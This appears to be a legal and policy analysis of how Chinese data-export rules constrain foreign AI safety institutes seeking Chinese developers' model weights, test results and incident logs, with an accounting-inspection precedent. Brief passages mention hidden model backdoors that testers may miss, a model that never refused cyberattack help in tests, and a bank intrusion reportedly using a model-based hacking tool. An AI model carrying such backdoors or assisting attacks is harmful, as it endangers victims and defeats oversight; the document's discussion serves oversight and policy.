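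The developer's argument is stronger for an ordinary account, because the service answers automatically and the company may not know that a customer works for a foreign government. If Article 36 applied anyway, a Chinese chatbot company would have to check whether each foreign user was a police officer or a judge before the model replied, and no Chinese authority appears to have asked for that.

A special account with the filters switched off differs from ordinary access because the developer has chosen to give it to a named institute and is showing that institute model behavior that ordinary customers cannot see. A careful company would ask for approval before opening such an account on servers in China. It would certainly ask before giving the institute a login to a database of past tests or incidents, since the institute would then be retrieving the company's existing records.

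### What outside testing cannot show

An institute that runs published weights on its own servers learns little about the protections on the developer's service. AISI explains that monitoring, classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers) and bans on abusive users depend on controlling access to the model. Once anyone can run a copy, the developer can no longer apply them to everyone. CAISI warns that tests on Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on safeguards. In ten tests, GLM-5.2 never refused to help build cyberattacks, but Z.ai might have blocked the same requests on its service.

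An institute could learn more about those protections by opening an account and trying to get past them. It would still not see how many users the company had banned, how often its classifiers missed something or what staff did afterwards.

Tests also leave gaps in what an institute knows about training. CAISI's job includes looking for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular phrase or situation can set off. A tester who never tries the right trigger may miss them. The House committees warn that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Records of the training data and of changes to the model would help an investigator, but a developer in Beijing would normally need approval to hand over these internal documents from its servers there.

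### Unpublished weights and internal test results

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During those two weeks, an institute that wanted the weights would have had to ask Z.ai for them. If the weights were on servers in China, sending them would have been the clearest case under Article 36, because the company would have been giving a stored file directly to the institute.

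After the two weeks, an institute could download the model. NIST lists a later item on GLM-5.3, and the House committees report that NIST identified it as the most cyber-capable model with published weights so far. The rule would therefore have delayed an institute by two weeks, but its findings could have affected the release only during that time because, as AISI points out, nobody can recall weights after publication.

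According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai also planned to give selected launch partners access first, and to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users in a "trusted access" programme. A foreign institute that joined such a programme would presumably have to identify itself, so Z.ai could no longer argue that it did not know it was dealing with a foreign government.

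China could also block a transfer of unpublished weights under separate rules, such as the draft export controls on AI technology that it proposed in October 2026. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions could end the access that institutes have used for most of their testing of Chinese models.

Article 36 treats internal test results the same way as weights, though test results are usually easier to send. CAISI found that Z.ai had published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyberattacks, safeguards or attempts to hijack the model when it acts as an agent. Z.ai may have run such tests without publishing the results. If so, a spreadsheet of scores on a Beijing server would be data stored in China, and Z.ai would need approval to email it to CAISI. If Z.ai published the same scores in a technical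 report, CAISI could read them there.

A developer could also repeat the tests outside China. If a subsidiary in Singapore downloaded the published model, tested it and kept the results on its own server, Article 36 would not cover them. For an unreleased model, the developer would first have to send the weights to Singapore, and officials might ask why.

### Incident records and chat logs

The developer of an open-weight model may have no record of an incident. AISI notes that people can run these models privately "with no data returning to the model providers". If a criminal does this, the useful logs are on the criminal's own machine or with the company that rented out the server, so an institute may not be able to get them from the developer in China.

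The House committees describe a case in South Korea in which an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran the model privately, DeepSeek would have no logs of the attack. If the tool sent its prompts to DeepSeek's service, the company might have a full record of what the attacker asked and when. A foreign institute could not obtain that record from a server in China without approval, and because the case involves a crime, the criminal assistance law might also apply.

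A developer may also write its own report on an incident it learned about from the news or a user. The report is a new record, even if every fact in it came from abroad, so sending it to the institute requires approval if the developer keeps it in China. The institute could instead get the original facts from the foreign victim, who does not need China's permission to share them.

Articles 36 and 41 apply regardless of the user's nationality, so both cover a German user's chat log if the developer stores it in Beijing. Article 36 would also cover an anonymised version of the log, and even a table showing only how many users had asked about making a weapon.

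Users abroad can often help the institute directly. If the German user has saved the conversation on a laptop in Berlin, neither article would prevent the user from giving it to a foreign institute, because both the copy and the user are outside China. This works well when the user is a victim or a researcher who found a flaw, but a user who was trying to commit a crime is unlikely to volunteer the conversation.

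### Spoken answers by staff

If officials follow CTILS's view of testimony, a spoken explanation is not yet a record. An engineer in Hangzhou who explains from memory how a filter works would therefore not clearly be providing stored data. If an official in London takes notes on the explanation, the record is first created in London.

Video meetings make the distinction less useful, because the software often records the call and produces a transcript. If the developer hosts the meeting on a server in China and sends the recording afterwards, it provides a stored record. Sharing a screen with test results is also risky, since the official abroad can then read data from a Chinese server. An engineer who reads a confidential table aloud has passed on the contents of a record without sending a file. A developer could argue that Article 36 covers only the file, but officials would probably see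 this as evasion.

Chinese officials may also object to a foreign institute calling an engineer in China at all. China's ban on foreign courts questioning witnesses there extends to telephone and video calls, according to CTILS. That ban concerns court proceedings, and a technical discussion with an institute is very different from questioning a witness, but the ban suggests that officials could see a foreign authority's call to an engineer as an official act on Chinese territory. The risk would be lower if the engineer gave a general talk, open to everyone, at a conference abroad and took no internal files.

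### Copies held by a subsidiary or a cloud provider

A Chinese developer's foreign subsidiary may store its own customers' logs, and a foreign cloud company may run the developer's published models for its clients. An institute can ask either company for records that have never been in China. The cloud company may have promised the developer confidentiality, but that is a contractual obligation. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, for example, requires some businesses that sell the model as a service to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

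If the subsidiary must fetch the logs from a server in Beijing to answer, the transfer begins with data stored in China, and officials may hold the Chinese company responsible. Copies the subsidiary already had for customer support carry less risk, unless somebody expected a foreign authority to request them.

### Sending data through an affiliate, a lawyer or a private evaluator

A developer that does not want to ask for approval may be tempted to send the data to someone else first. The CTILS lawyers describe companies doing this in criminal matters. These companies fear punishment abroad if they refuse to cooperate, but also fear that the Chinese authorities will reject their application, so they pass the evidence through a foreign lawyer or affiliate. The lawyers warn that disguising such a transfer as an ordinary export carries legal risks in China.

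For civil cases, CTILS suggests naming a foreign affiliate or law firm as the recipient instead of the foreign court, which may be unwilling to help a company complete the ordinary export procedures. This is the same route as in the criminal example, but here it helps the company complete a procedure that officials have told it to use, rather than hiding the transfer from the office that should review it.

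This civil practice is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 36, because a foreign court is a judicial body. If officials let evidence go to a court under the ordinary procedures, they might one day let test results go to an institute in the same way. But CTILS notes that the practice has changed several times and may change again, and it does not discuss AI safety institutes. Without official confirmation, a developer that believes an institute falls under Article 36 should rely on the warning about criminal matters rather than on the civil practice.

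A developer can still consult a foreign lawyer about an institute's request, and the lawyer may need to see some of the documents to give advice. At that stage, only the lawyer has received them. If the lawyer then forwards them to the institute on the developer's instructions, the developer has in effect provided them itself.

Private evaluators are the most likely intermediaries in AI safety. CAISI's mandate includes voluntary agreements with evaluators as well as developers, and AISI has worked with the private company Irregular on testing methods. A Chinese developer might therefore give unpublished test records to a private laboratory abroad and later learn that the laboratory is working for an institute. If the institute had hired the laboratory to collect the records and the developer knew this, officials would have good reason to treat the transfer as one made to the institute.

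The developer has a much better case if it hired the laboratory for its own purposes and the laboratory later shared the results without the developer's knowledge. It can strengthen that case in advance by asking who is paying for the work and by adding a contract term that bars the laboratory from giving unpublished records to any government without the developer's consent. If the laboratory asks for that consent, the developer will know where the records are going and will have to consider Article 36 before it agrees.

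## How a developer could seek approval

A developer that believes an institute is a foreign judicial or law enforcement body needs permission from the "competent authority" before sending it any data stored in China. Articles 36 and 41 do not name that authority, prescribe a form or set a deadline. The Review Office handles criminal cases. For other requests, a developer has to rely on the general division of duties in the Data Security Law, one ministry's rules and lawyers' accounts of civil cases.

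### Who could approve an AI request

Articles 5 and 6 of the Data Security Law assign general responsibility for data security. Article 5 puts the central leading body for national security in charge of policy and coordination. Under Article 6, local governments and ministries are responsible for the data they handle in their work, regulators supervise their industries, the police and state security agencies act within their fields, and the CAC coordinates the supervision of network data. Several of these bodies could claim authority over a request about an AI model, or refer the developer to another. JD Supra describes applicants who received inconsistent instructions from authorities that passed responsibility to one another.

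Article 21 of the industry ministry's data security measures, in force since January 2023, repeats the rule in Article 36 and names the ministry as the approver. The measures apply to software and information technology companies, which should include most AI developers. However, Article 21 covers only requests from foreign enforcement bodies for industry, telecoms and radio. A company would know where to apply if a foreign telecoms regulator asked it for data, but the UK AI Security Institute is not such a regulator. Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT is a closer case because it regulates telecoms as well as AI. Even where Article 21 applies, the measures contain no application form or time limit.

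Article 21 suggests that each Chinese regulator deals with its own foreign counterparts, and the Securities Law likewise requires the securities regulator's consent. An AI safety institute has no obvious counterpart in China with this power. The CAC is probably the nearest, since it oversees the registration of generative AI services for the public, but no Chinese text authorizes it to approve these transfers. The Ministry of Justice would be a more appropriate authority if the request resembled judicial assistance.

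### How the Ministry of Justice handled civil evidence

Civil lawsuits offer the best evidence of how approval has worked outside criminal cases. CTILS describes three stages in the process, based on its lawyers' dealings with officials in several cases.

Before 2023, a company that wanted to give evidence to a foreign court or arbitral tribunal applied to the Ministry of Justice's Judicial Assistance Exchange Center. It submitted a letter describing the case and the parties, a list of each document's title and purpose, the documents themselves and a legal opinion. The Center reviewed these jointly with the Supreme People's Court and the CAC, and the company had to wait for approval.

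In 2024 the Center stopped accepting applications about arbitration and left that evidence to the ordinary export procedures. It still reviewed evidence for court cases, with the same documents and joint review. By July 2025 it had told the lawyers that it no longer accepted any civil evidence. Unless the evidence contains state secrets, a company now follows the ordinary procedures even if the recipient is a court. If there is too little data to trigger those procedures, the company can send it without seeking approval.

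The change that relaxed officials' approach to foreign courts also removed the one office that used to issue approvals. Even if officials were equally relaxed about AI safety institutes, a developer that wrote to the Center about an institute's request would probably be told that the Center does not handle such requests. That answer would not be an approval, and Article 36 makes no exception for a company that cannot find an authority willing to decide.

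A foreign court can request evidence from the Ministry of Justice under the Hague Evidence Convention, or from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs if its country has not joined. The Supreme People's Court reviews the request and passes it to a local court, which collects the evidence. CTILS reports that evidence approved in this way can leave China without going through the CAC's procedures. An institute cannot use this channel for a safety study because it is not a court and has no civil case.

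### An application from autumn 2022

JD Supra gives a step-by-step account of one application under the older practice, apparently in the arbitration where the ministry treated the tribunal as a judicial body:

1. The applicant sent the Ministry of Justice a written application with supporting documents.
2. The ministry reviewed the evidence together with the Supreme People's Court and the cyberspace authority.
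3. After approving the transfer, the ministry issued a letter of approval.
4. The applicant could then send the evidence abroad on the terms of the letter.

The supporting documents could include an application form, the applicant's own assessment of the transfer's risks, and the legal documents between the applicant and the foreign recipient. Applicants commonly added a list of the evidence and a report from a mainland Chinese law firm. JD Supra does not give the length of this review. It says reviews had no fixed timeline and could take months, depending on the case's importance and complexity.

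The first three documents come from the CAC's rules on security assessments, so the ministry seems to have reused the file required for data exports to make a judicial assistance decision. A developer could prepare the same file for a request from an AI safety institute, whichever authority agreed to read it. The file would describe the institute's study instead of the legal case, list the test results or incident records, and explain what the institute would do with them. The documents between the developer and the institute would be the hardest to obtain, because the institute, a government body, would have to agree to their terms.

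### Plans for new legislation in 2026

In September 2026, Vice Minister of Justice Wu Yanjun said that the ministry planned to coordinate legislative work on international judicial assistance in civil and commercial matters over the next five years, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026). Wu gave no date for a draft.

China is unlikely to pass a law on civil judicial assistance soon. The national legislature's plan for 2026, as amended in April, lists 15 bills already under review, 19 for a first reading, and some preparatory projects, but no such law is among them. The plan does allow the legislature to add bills on foreign-related law when the need arises.

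A civil assistance law might name the authority that approves transfers to foreign courts, but it might not mention technical agencies. The legislature's preparatory projects also include legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. That would be a more natural place to deal with foreign requests about models, but the plan gives no details of its contents. It is still as unclear as it was in 2021 which authority would give approval.

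### The ordinary export procedures

If an institute falls outside Articles 36 and 41, a developer needs to consider only the ordinary export procedures, unless a special restriction such as an export control applies. These procedures depend on the kind of data and the number of people it concerns. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024) set the current thresholds. The table applies them to a company that does not operate critical infrastructure. Its figures are the number of people whose information the company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

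| Data leaving China | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Neither personal information nor important data | None |
| Non-sensitive personal information of fewer than 100,000 people | None |
| Non-sensitive personal information of 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information of fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive personal information of more than 1 million people, or sensitive personal information of more than 10,000 | CAC security assessment |
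| Important data, in any amount | CAC security assessment |

No minimum applies to sensitive information, so even a single chat about a user's illness requires a standard contract or certification. Under the CAC's standard contract, sensitive information also includes biometric data, religious beliefs, financial accounts, a person's movements and any personal information about a child under 14.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) warns in its filing guide that a company cannot avoid a security assessment by splitting a large transfer into smaller ones. Under the filing guide, as under the car industry's draft guide, remote access from abroad counts as an export. In early 2026 the CAC explained that a company that crosses the upper threshold partway through the year must apply for a security assessment, which also covers the personal information it has already exported under standard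 contracts or certification, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026).

#### The exemptions

The 2024 provisions exempt some transfers of personal information, regardless of size. A company can send what it needs to perform a contract with the person concerned, such as a hotel booking, or to manage its own staff across borders. It can also send information in an emergency to protect someone's life, health or property. In October 2025 the CAC said that companies should read these exemptions narrowly (Arnold & Porter, 2025). A developer might use the emergency exemption if a chat showed that a user abroad was in immediate danger, but could hardly use it for a study of last year's incidents.

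Another exemption may help developers with foreign customers. A company that collected personal information abroad and sent it to China for processing can send it out again without any of the three procedures, provided the company has not added personal information or important data from China. A German user's chats might qualify if the developer collected them through a subsidiary in Germany. The exemption does not affect Article 36.

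#### When AI records are important data

Test scores usually contain no personal information, so they can leave China freely unless they are important data. The CAC confirmed in April 2025 that data that are neither personal nor important can flow across borders, according to DLA Piper's *China CAC publishes official Q&As for cross-border data transfer regulation* (2025). Under the 2024 provisions, a company need not apply for a security assessment of data if no authority has told the company, or announced publicly, that the data are important.

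That rule gives developers some protection, but the published lists are incomplete. Yin and colleagues call them "spotty" and expect regulators to treat high-technology data relevant to national security as important. The industry ministry's measures include data whose leak would affect AI in ways related to national security. Unpublished results showing how well a model can attack power stations might meet that description, but a table showing how often it refuses to write insults probably would not.

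Under the 2024 provisions, a free trade zone can draw up a "negative list" of data that needs one of the three procedures, and companies in the zone can export anything else without them. The AI training data section of Beijing's 2025 negative list classifies valuable, sensitive research data related to the industry's competitiveness as important data, and gives source code, base-model data and test data as examples. A Beijing developer could therefore need a security assessment to export test data, even if it contains no personal information. But the list defines training data as the samples used to train a model, so it is unclear whether this entry covers safety test results.

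The Beijing list is more lenient on personal information. For model training, algorithm development and product testing, a developer can send text abroad without any procedure if it contains sensitive information about fewer than 10,000 people. From 10,000 people, the developer needs a standard contract or certification, and from 100,000, a security assessment. A developer would struggle to apply these thresholds to incident records, because it would be sending them to a foreign institute to explain what went wrong, not to train a model.

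A company must file before using Beijing's negative list for data exports. Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）申报指南（2026版）* (2026) gives district officials 10 working days to review the documents. The city's internet regulator then leads a joint review with other departments. Shanghai extended its own list to the whole city in April 2026, but China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) shows that Shanghai's list covers reinsurance, shipping, commercial trade and meteorology, not AI.

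### Why an institute may refuse the standard contract

The standard contract is an agreement between the company exporting personal information and the foreign recipient. It defines the recipient as any organisation or individual outside China, which is broad enough to include a government institute. Its stated purpose is to make the recipient handle the information to the standard Chinese law requires.

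Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's rules on standard contracts, the parties must use the official text and can add only terms that do not conflict with it. If a British government lawyer objected to a clause in the official text, the developer could not remove it.

A government lawyer would probably object to several of the contract's terms. The recipient agrees to supervision by the Chinese regulator, which includes answering its questions and cooperating with its inspections. Chinese law governs the contract, and the people whose information it covers can enforce some of its terms. The contract also restricts passing the information to others abroad. A British institute that signed would give a Chinese government office a say in how a British department handled its files. It might also have trouble keeping its promises if a British court ordered disclosure or another department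 asked for the records.

The developer must also assess how the transfer would affect the people concerned, including whether the law in the recipient's country could interfere with the contract. It can start exporting once the contract takes effect, and must file the contract and the assessment with the provincial internet regulator within 10 working days. If the institute later wanted to use the records for a different purpose or keep them longer, the developer would have to repeat the assessment, amend or replace the contract, and file again.

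CMS's *China issues Measures for the Certification of the Cross-Border Transfer* explains that certification is the alternative for transfers of the same size. An approved body examines how the parties protect the information. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026. A company must inform the people concerned, obtain their separate consent and complete an impact assessment before it applies, according to China Daily's *China improves regulations on personal information outbound transfer* (2025). Certification avoids the official contract text, but the institute would probably still have to make binding promises about the data. An institute that refused to answer to a Chinese regulator might be just as reluctant to answer to a Chinese certifier.

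Naming an affiliate as the recipient, as CTILS suggests for foreign courts, would not remove the difficulty. The affiliate could sign the contract, but it would then have to follow the contract's restrictions when passing the records to the institute.

### A worked example: 300 incident records

Suppose the UK AI Security Institute asks a developer in Hangzhou for 300 records of incidents in which people misused its chatbot. The records contain the chats of 6,000 users in China, 400 of whom discussed their health. The developer stores everything in Hangzhou, does not operate critical infrastructure and has exported no other personal information this year. No police force or prosecutor is involved.

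#### If the institute is outside Article 36

The developer first checks whether any record is important data. If no authority has told the developer that the data is important or publicly designated it as such, the developer does not need a security assessment on that ground. It would still be sensible to remove any chat that contains working instructions for a weapon or an attack on a power grid.

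The thresholds then depend on the number of people, so having only 300 records makes no difference. The developer needs no procedure for the 5,600 users who did not discuss their health, provided their chats contain nothing else sensitive, because they are far below the limit of 100,000. The other 400 are below the 10,000 limit for sensitive information, but the developer still needs a standard contract or certification for them, because that requirement applies however few people are involved. The same requirement would apply if all 6,000 users had discussed their health.

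Earlier exports could change this result. If the developer had already sent sensitive information about 9,700 other people abroad since January, these 400 would bring the total to 10,100. The developer would then need a security assessment.

The developer must also tell users that it intends to send their information to the institute, and why. Hunton's *China Publishes Official Q&A on Administrative Policies for Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2026) summarises CAC guidance from July on this duty. Users must normally give separate consent, for example through a pop-up window, and general consent to the chatbot's terms is not enough. A company doesn't need consent in some situations, such as when it has a legal duty to process the information, but a voluntary request from the UK institute creates no such duty. The developer would therefore have to ask people who had misused its chatbot to let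 a foreign government read what they wrote, and many would refuse or ignore the message.

If the developer removed the 400 health chats, it would not need a contract or certification, but it would still have to inform the remaining users and obtain their consent. Anonymising all the chats would remove all of these requirements.

#### If the institute is inside Article 36

In this case the developer needs approval for every record, and records that identify users need it under both articles. The 400 health chats no longer affect this requirement, and neither the users' consent nor a standard contract would replace the approval.

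| What the developer sends | Institute outside Article 36 | Institute inside Article 36 |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 records with the users' chats | Standard contract or certification, plus notice and usually consent | Approval under both articles |
| The records without sensitive information | No export procedure, but notice and usually consent | Approval under both articles |
| Fully anonymised records | No procedure, unless they contain important data | Approval under Article 36 |
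| A table of incident types and totals | No procedure, unless it contains important data | Approval under Article 36 |

The developer could prepare an application like the one from autumn 2022, but would not know whether to send it to the Ministry of Justice, the CAC or the industry ministry. The developer also would not know whether approval would exempt it from the ordinary export procedures. Approval does so in criminal cases and when a Chinese court grants a foreign court's request, so an exemption would make sense here too. A careful applicant would ask the authority to confirm the exemption in the letter of approval.

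### What a developer can do in practice

The developer should first ask the institute what the legal basis for its request is, whether the developer has to answer, what happens if it does not, and whether the institute plans to share the records with a regulator or the police. The developer should get the answers in writing, because it may later have to show Chinese officials why it treated the request as voluntary. If the request stems from a criminal case, the Review Office is responsible for it.

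Next, the two sides can try to narrow the request. An institute that asks for 300 full records may only want to know which safeguard failed most often. The developer could answer that with a one-page table, or with 20 typical incidents rewritten without the users' words. Publishing the table might avoid the need for approval. JD Supra recommends narrowing the evidence before approaching the authorities, since applicants who submit everything risk refusal and delay. The CAC also expects companies to export no more personal information than they need. In its July guidance, it said that a company may not send job applicants' résumés to a foreign affiliate that has no part in the hiring decision. By the same reasoning, an institute studying a faulty filter does not need the users' telephone numbers.

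Deleting names is not enough to remove personal information, because a user who mentions a rare disease, a small town and an employer may be identifiable from the chat alone. The developer should search the text for such combinations, and rewrite or leave out chats that it cannot safely anonymise. It should do this in China, before anyone abroad can open the files, because even remote access counts as an export.

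With a smaller set of records, the developer can consult officials. The CAC runs a hotline for questions about security assessments and standard contracts, and has published answers to some of them, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer* (2025). Beijing has a cross-border data service centre with four sites, including one in Haidian, where many AI companies have offices. The sites offer advice on policy and compliance, according to the city's explanation of its latest data reforms. Staff at these services deal mainly with ordinary data exports, so they may be unable to answer a question about Article 36.

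The developer should therefore also write to its industry regulator and the Ministry of Justice. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) gives an address and telephone number for the ministry's International Legal Cooperation Center on its contact page, *China*. The center appears to be the same office that used to review civil evidence. The letter should describe the institute's powers, attach its request and list exactly what the developer wants to send. It should ask whether the transfer needs approval and, if so, from whom. A written answer is worth waiting for. If an official answers only by telephone, the developer should record the name, date and advice, although this note might not persuade a different authority later.

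Asking for approval carries a risk, because an official who has never considered the question may find it safest to refuse, and a developer that then sent the data would be defying that refusal. But a developer that believes Article 36 applies cannot lawfully send the data without asking.

In the meantime, the developer should reply to the institute. CTILS's model letter for criminal requests is a poor fit because it refers the sender to judicial assistance channels that an institute cannot use. The developer could instead write that it has received the request, is checking whether Chinese law requires approval, and will report back by a particular date. It should not say that Article 36 forbids the transfer, since that would concede that the institute is a law enforcement body before any official has said so. In the same letter, the developer can point the institute to the weights and technical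 reports it has already published, which the institute can use immediately.

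## What an agreement between governments could change

A developer that applies on its own may never find an office willing to decide. Governments have another route, set out in the first sentence of Article 36, before the ban. In the official English version, the Chinese authorities handle foreign requests under the relevant laws and China's treaties or agreements, or under "the principles of equality and reciprocity". DigiChina's translation has "mutual benefit", but 互惠 is the usual legal term for reciprocity. Article 41 opens the same way for personal information.

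### Requests from one government to another

The Chinese blocking rules provide for requests made to the Chinese government. If the UK institute wanted a Hangzhou developer's test results, the British government could write to a Chinese authority, which would check the request against any agreement between the two countries, ask the developer for the results and decide what to release. The developer would not have to judge alone whether the institute was a law enforcement body. If the authority refused, the British government would have to take up the refusal with Beijing rather than with the company.

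An agreement would not lift the ban by itself, because the second sentence of Article 36 still requires approval and the final text makes no exception for transfers that a treaty permits. But the Chinese authority could approve some transfers in advance, for example by announcing that any developer may send a named institute test scores that contain no personal information. Neither article rules out such a general approval, though no Chinese authority appears to have given one.

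Neither article defines "agreement". China's 1990 law on concluding treaties covers agreements made in the name of the state, the government or a government department, so a text signed by two ministries could probably qualify. A joint statement after a summit is a weaker basis, because it seldom includes a procedure for handling requests.

Without an agreement, China can still answer a request on the basis of reciprocity, if the other government would do the same for China. This could be difficult for CAISI, because American developers give it unpublished information voluntarily and it could not make them let the Chinese government see it. The EU AI Office can compel developers to provide information, but Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement.

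The Chinese authority would also need a legal basis for collecting the records. The criminal assistance law provides one in criminal cases. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the 2023 interim measures on generative AI services, which require providers to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms to Chinese regulators. The measures contain no provision on collecting information for a foreign government, so an agreement might depend on the developer's willingness to help unless China changed its rules.

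China's many mutual legal assistance treaties do not solve this problem, because the criminal treaties do not cover routine safety evaluations. The treaties do name the offices that exchange requests and usually limit how the evidence may be used, and an AI agreement could do both.

### How American inspectors got access to Chinese audit files

The closest precedent comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that Congress created in 2002 and the SEC oversees, inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It can fine these firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. Inspectors read a firm's working papers, the files that record what the auditors checked and found. For years China refused to let them do this freely. A 2013 memorandum allowed the PCAOB to request documents for enforcement investigations,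 but the board found China's cooperation inadequate.

Congress then penalized this refusal through the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December 2020, according to the National Law Review. The act required the SEC to identify listed companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not inspect, and to ban trading in their shares if this continued for three consecutive years. In December 2021, the PCAOB determined that it could not completely inspect or investigate audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. The law firm Davis Polk counted 15 affected audit firms, with more than 160 listed clients worth about $1.5 trillion. The trading ban could have started in 2024.

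On 26 August 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and China's finance ministry. It consisted of a general statement and two protocols, one on inspections and one on investigations, as Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* explains. The parties did not publish the text. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) calls it the board's most detailed agreement with China and describes three provisions:

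- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its staff can see complete working papers, with nothing removed, and keep the information they need.
- They can interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

The CSRC described the same agreement differently, saying that the Americans would obtain the working papers through the Chinese regulators and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews and assist with them. The two accounts are compatible if the Americans chose what to inspect and the Chinese regulators controlled how they received it. Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair at the time, said that inspectors would use "view only" procedures for some data, including personal information, which they could read but not copy.

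The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, called the deal a first step that the board still had to test before its next determination in December (PCAOB, 2022). More than 30 PCAOB staff went to Hong Kong that autumn and spent nine weeks examining audits by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC Hong Kong. On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its 2021 finding. Two weeks later Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

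China also dropped a 2009 requirement that reserved most on-site inspections of this kind for Chinese regulators. The CSRC's new confidentiality rules, which took effect in March 2023, refer instead to cross-border regulatory cooperation.

Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq in August 2022, doubted that the deal would last. But the PCAOB used its access, and in May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits it had examined and in three of the four by PwC Hong Kong. That November it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million in total after staff cheated on internal training tests. Chinese regulators had therefore accepted an arrangement that let a foreign body inspect and punish Chinese firms.

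The finding of access remained in force through 2025, and the PCAOB does not appear to have reversed it in 2026. The greater threat in 2025 came from Washington, where the House voted in May to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the proposal. If the PCAOB had been abolished, the SEC would have had to take over the arrangements with China or negotiate new ones.

### What the audit deal had that AI lacks

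China had resisted for more than a decade and signed in the second year of a three-year countdown. If it had refused, Chinese companies would have lost their American listings on a predictable date. An AI safety institute that relies on voluntary cooperation cannot make a comparable threat. If a developer in Beijing ignores CAISI's letter, CAISI can test the published model and report the results, but it cannot take the model off the market. The US Commerce Department can restrict Chinese companies in other ways, but no American law ties those restrictions to whether a developer shares its safety records.

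The PCAOB also had an obvious regulator to negotiate with. The CSRC supervised the securities business, and under the revised Securities Law companies needed its consent, among other things, before sending the documents abroad. The CSRC could therefore negotiate access and help authorise it. No Chinese regulator has comparable power over the results of AI safety tests, so several could claim the right to sign an agreement, and the security agencies would probably want to approve it.

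Both sides also knew what an audit file was. Professional standards require auditors to document their work, so an inspector can ask for an audit's working papers and notice if a section is missing. AI developers have no standard safety file. One company may keep full transcripts of its attempts to defeat a safeguard, while another saves only the final score. If the two governments agreed to share "safety test results", they could still disagree about whether that included the transcripts.

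On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the signing, five large and particularly sensitive state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced plans to delist from New York. They cited costs and low trading volumes, but their departure also reduced the number of state companies whose audit files American inspectors could examine. China would probably similarly want to exclude AI systems built for its armed forces or security services from an AI agreement.

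### China's counterpart to the institutes

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry, and it has no known regulatory powers.

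The association would be well suited to discussing how to test a model, but it could not grant the approval that Articles 36 and 41 require. A developer would gain little by sending its records to the EU AI Office through the association, because the association, as an organisation in China, would itself need approval to give stored data to a foreign law enforcement body.

The international network of AI safety institutes began work in November 2024 without China, and China does not appear to have joined since. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at the British summit of November 2023, and Chinese scientists take part in international research on AI safety. Neither the declaration nor the research sets terms for giving a company's records to a government.

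### The US-China dialogue in 2026

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed at the Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold a new round. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opened it in New York in September as part of the regular trade consultations, according to a Commerce Ministry statement in CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Having these two officials lead the dialogue gives it political weight, but neither runs an AI safety institute or a data regulator.

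On 26 September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that China and the United States would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" for AI. The quoted passages do not mention test results, developers or data. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Two days later, China's foreign ministry repeated its view that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

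The plan for an incident channel is more concrete. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for notifications about incidents that threaten national security. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the same state-media account that explained Decree 835, lists what the two sides still had to settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a side fails to report. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

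Such a channel could work without any developer sending data abroad. If a Chinese company's model broke into a foreign network, the company could report the facts to Chinese officials, who would decide what to tell the US government. The ban in Article 36 is aimed at organisations and individuals who give data to foreign authorities, and the article's first sentence describes officials answering through an agreed channel. But the Americans would learn only what Chinese officials chose to pass on, and CAISI could not check it against the logs.

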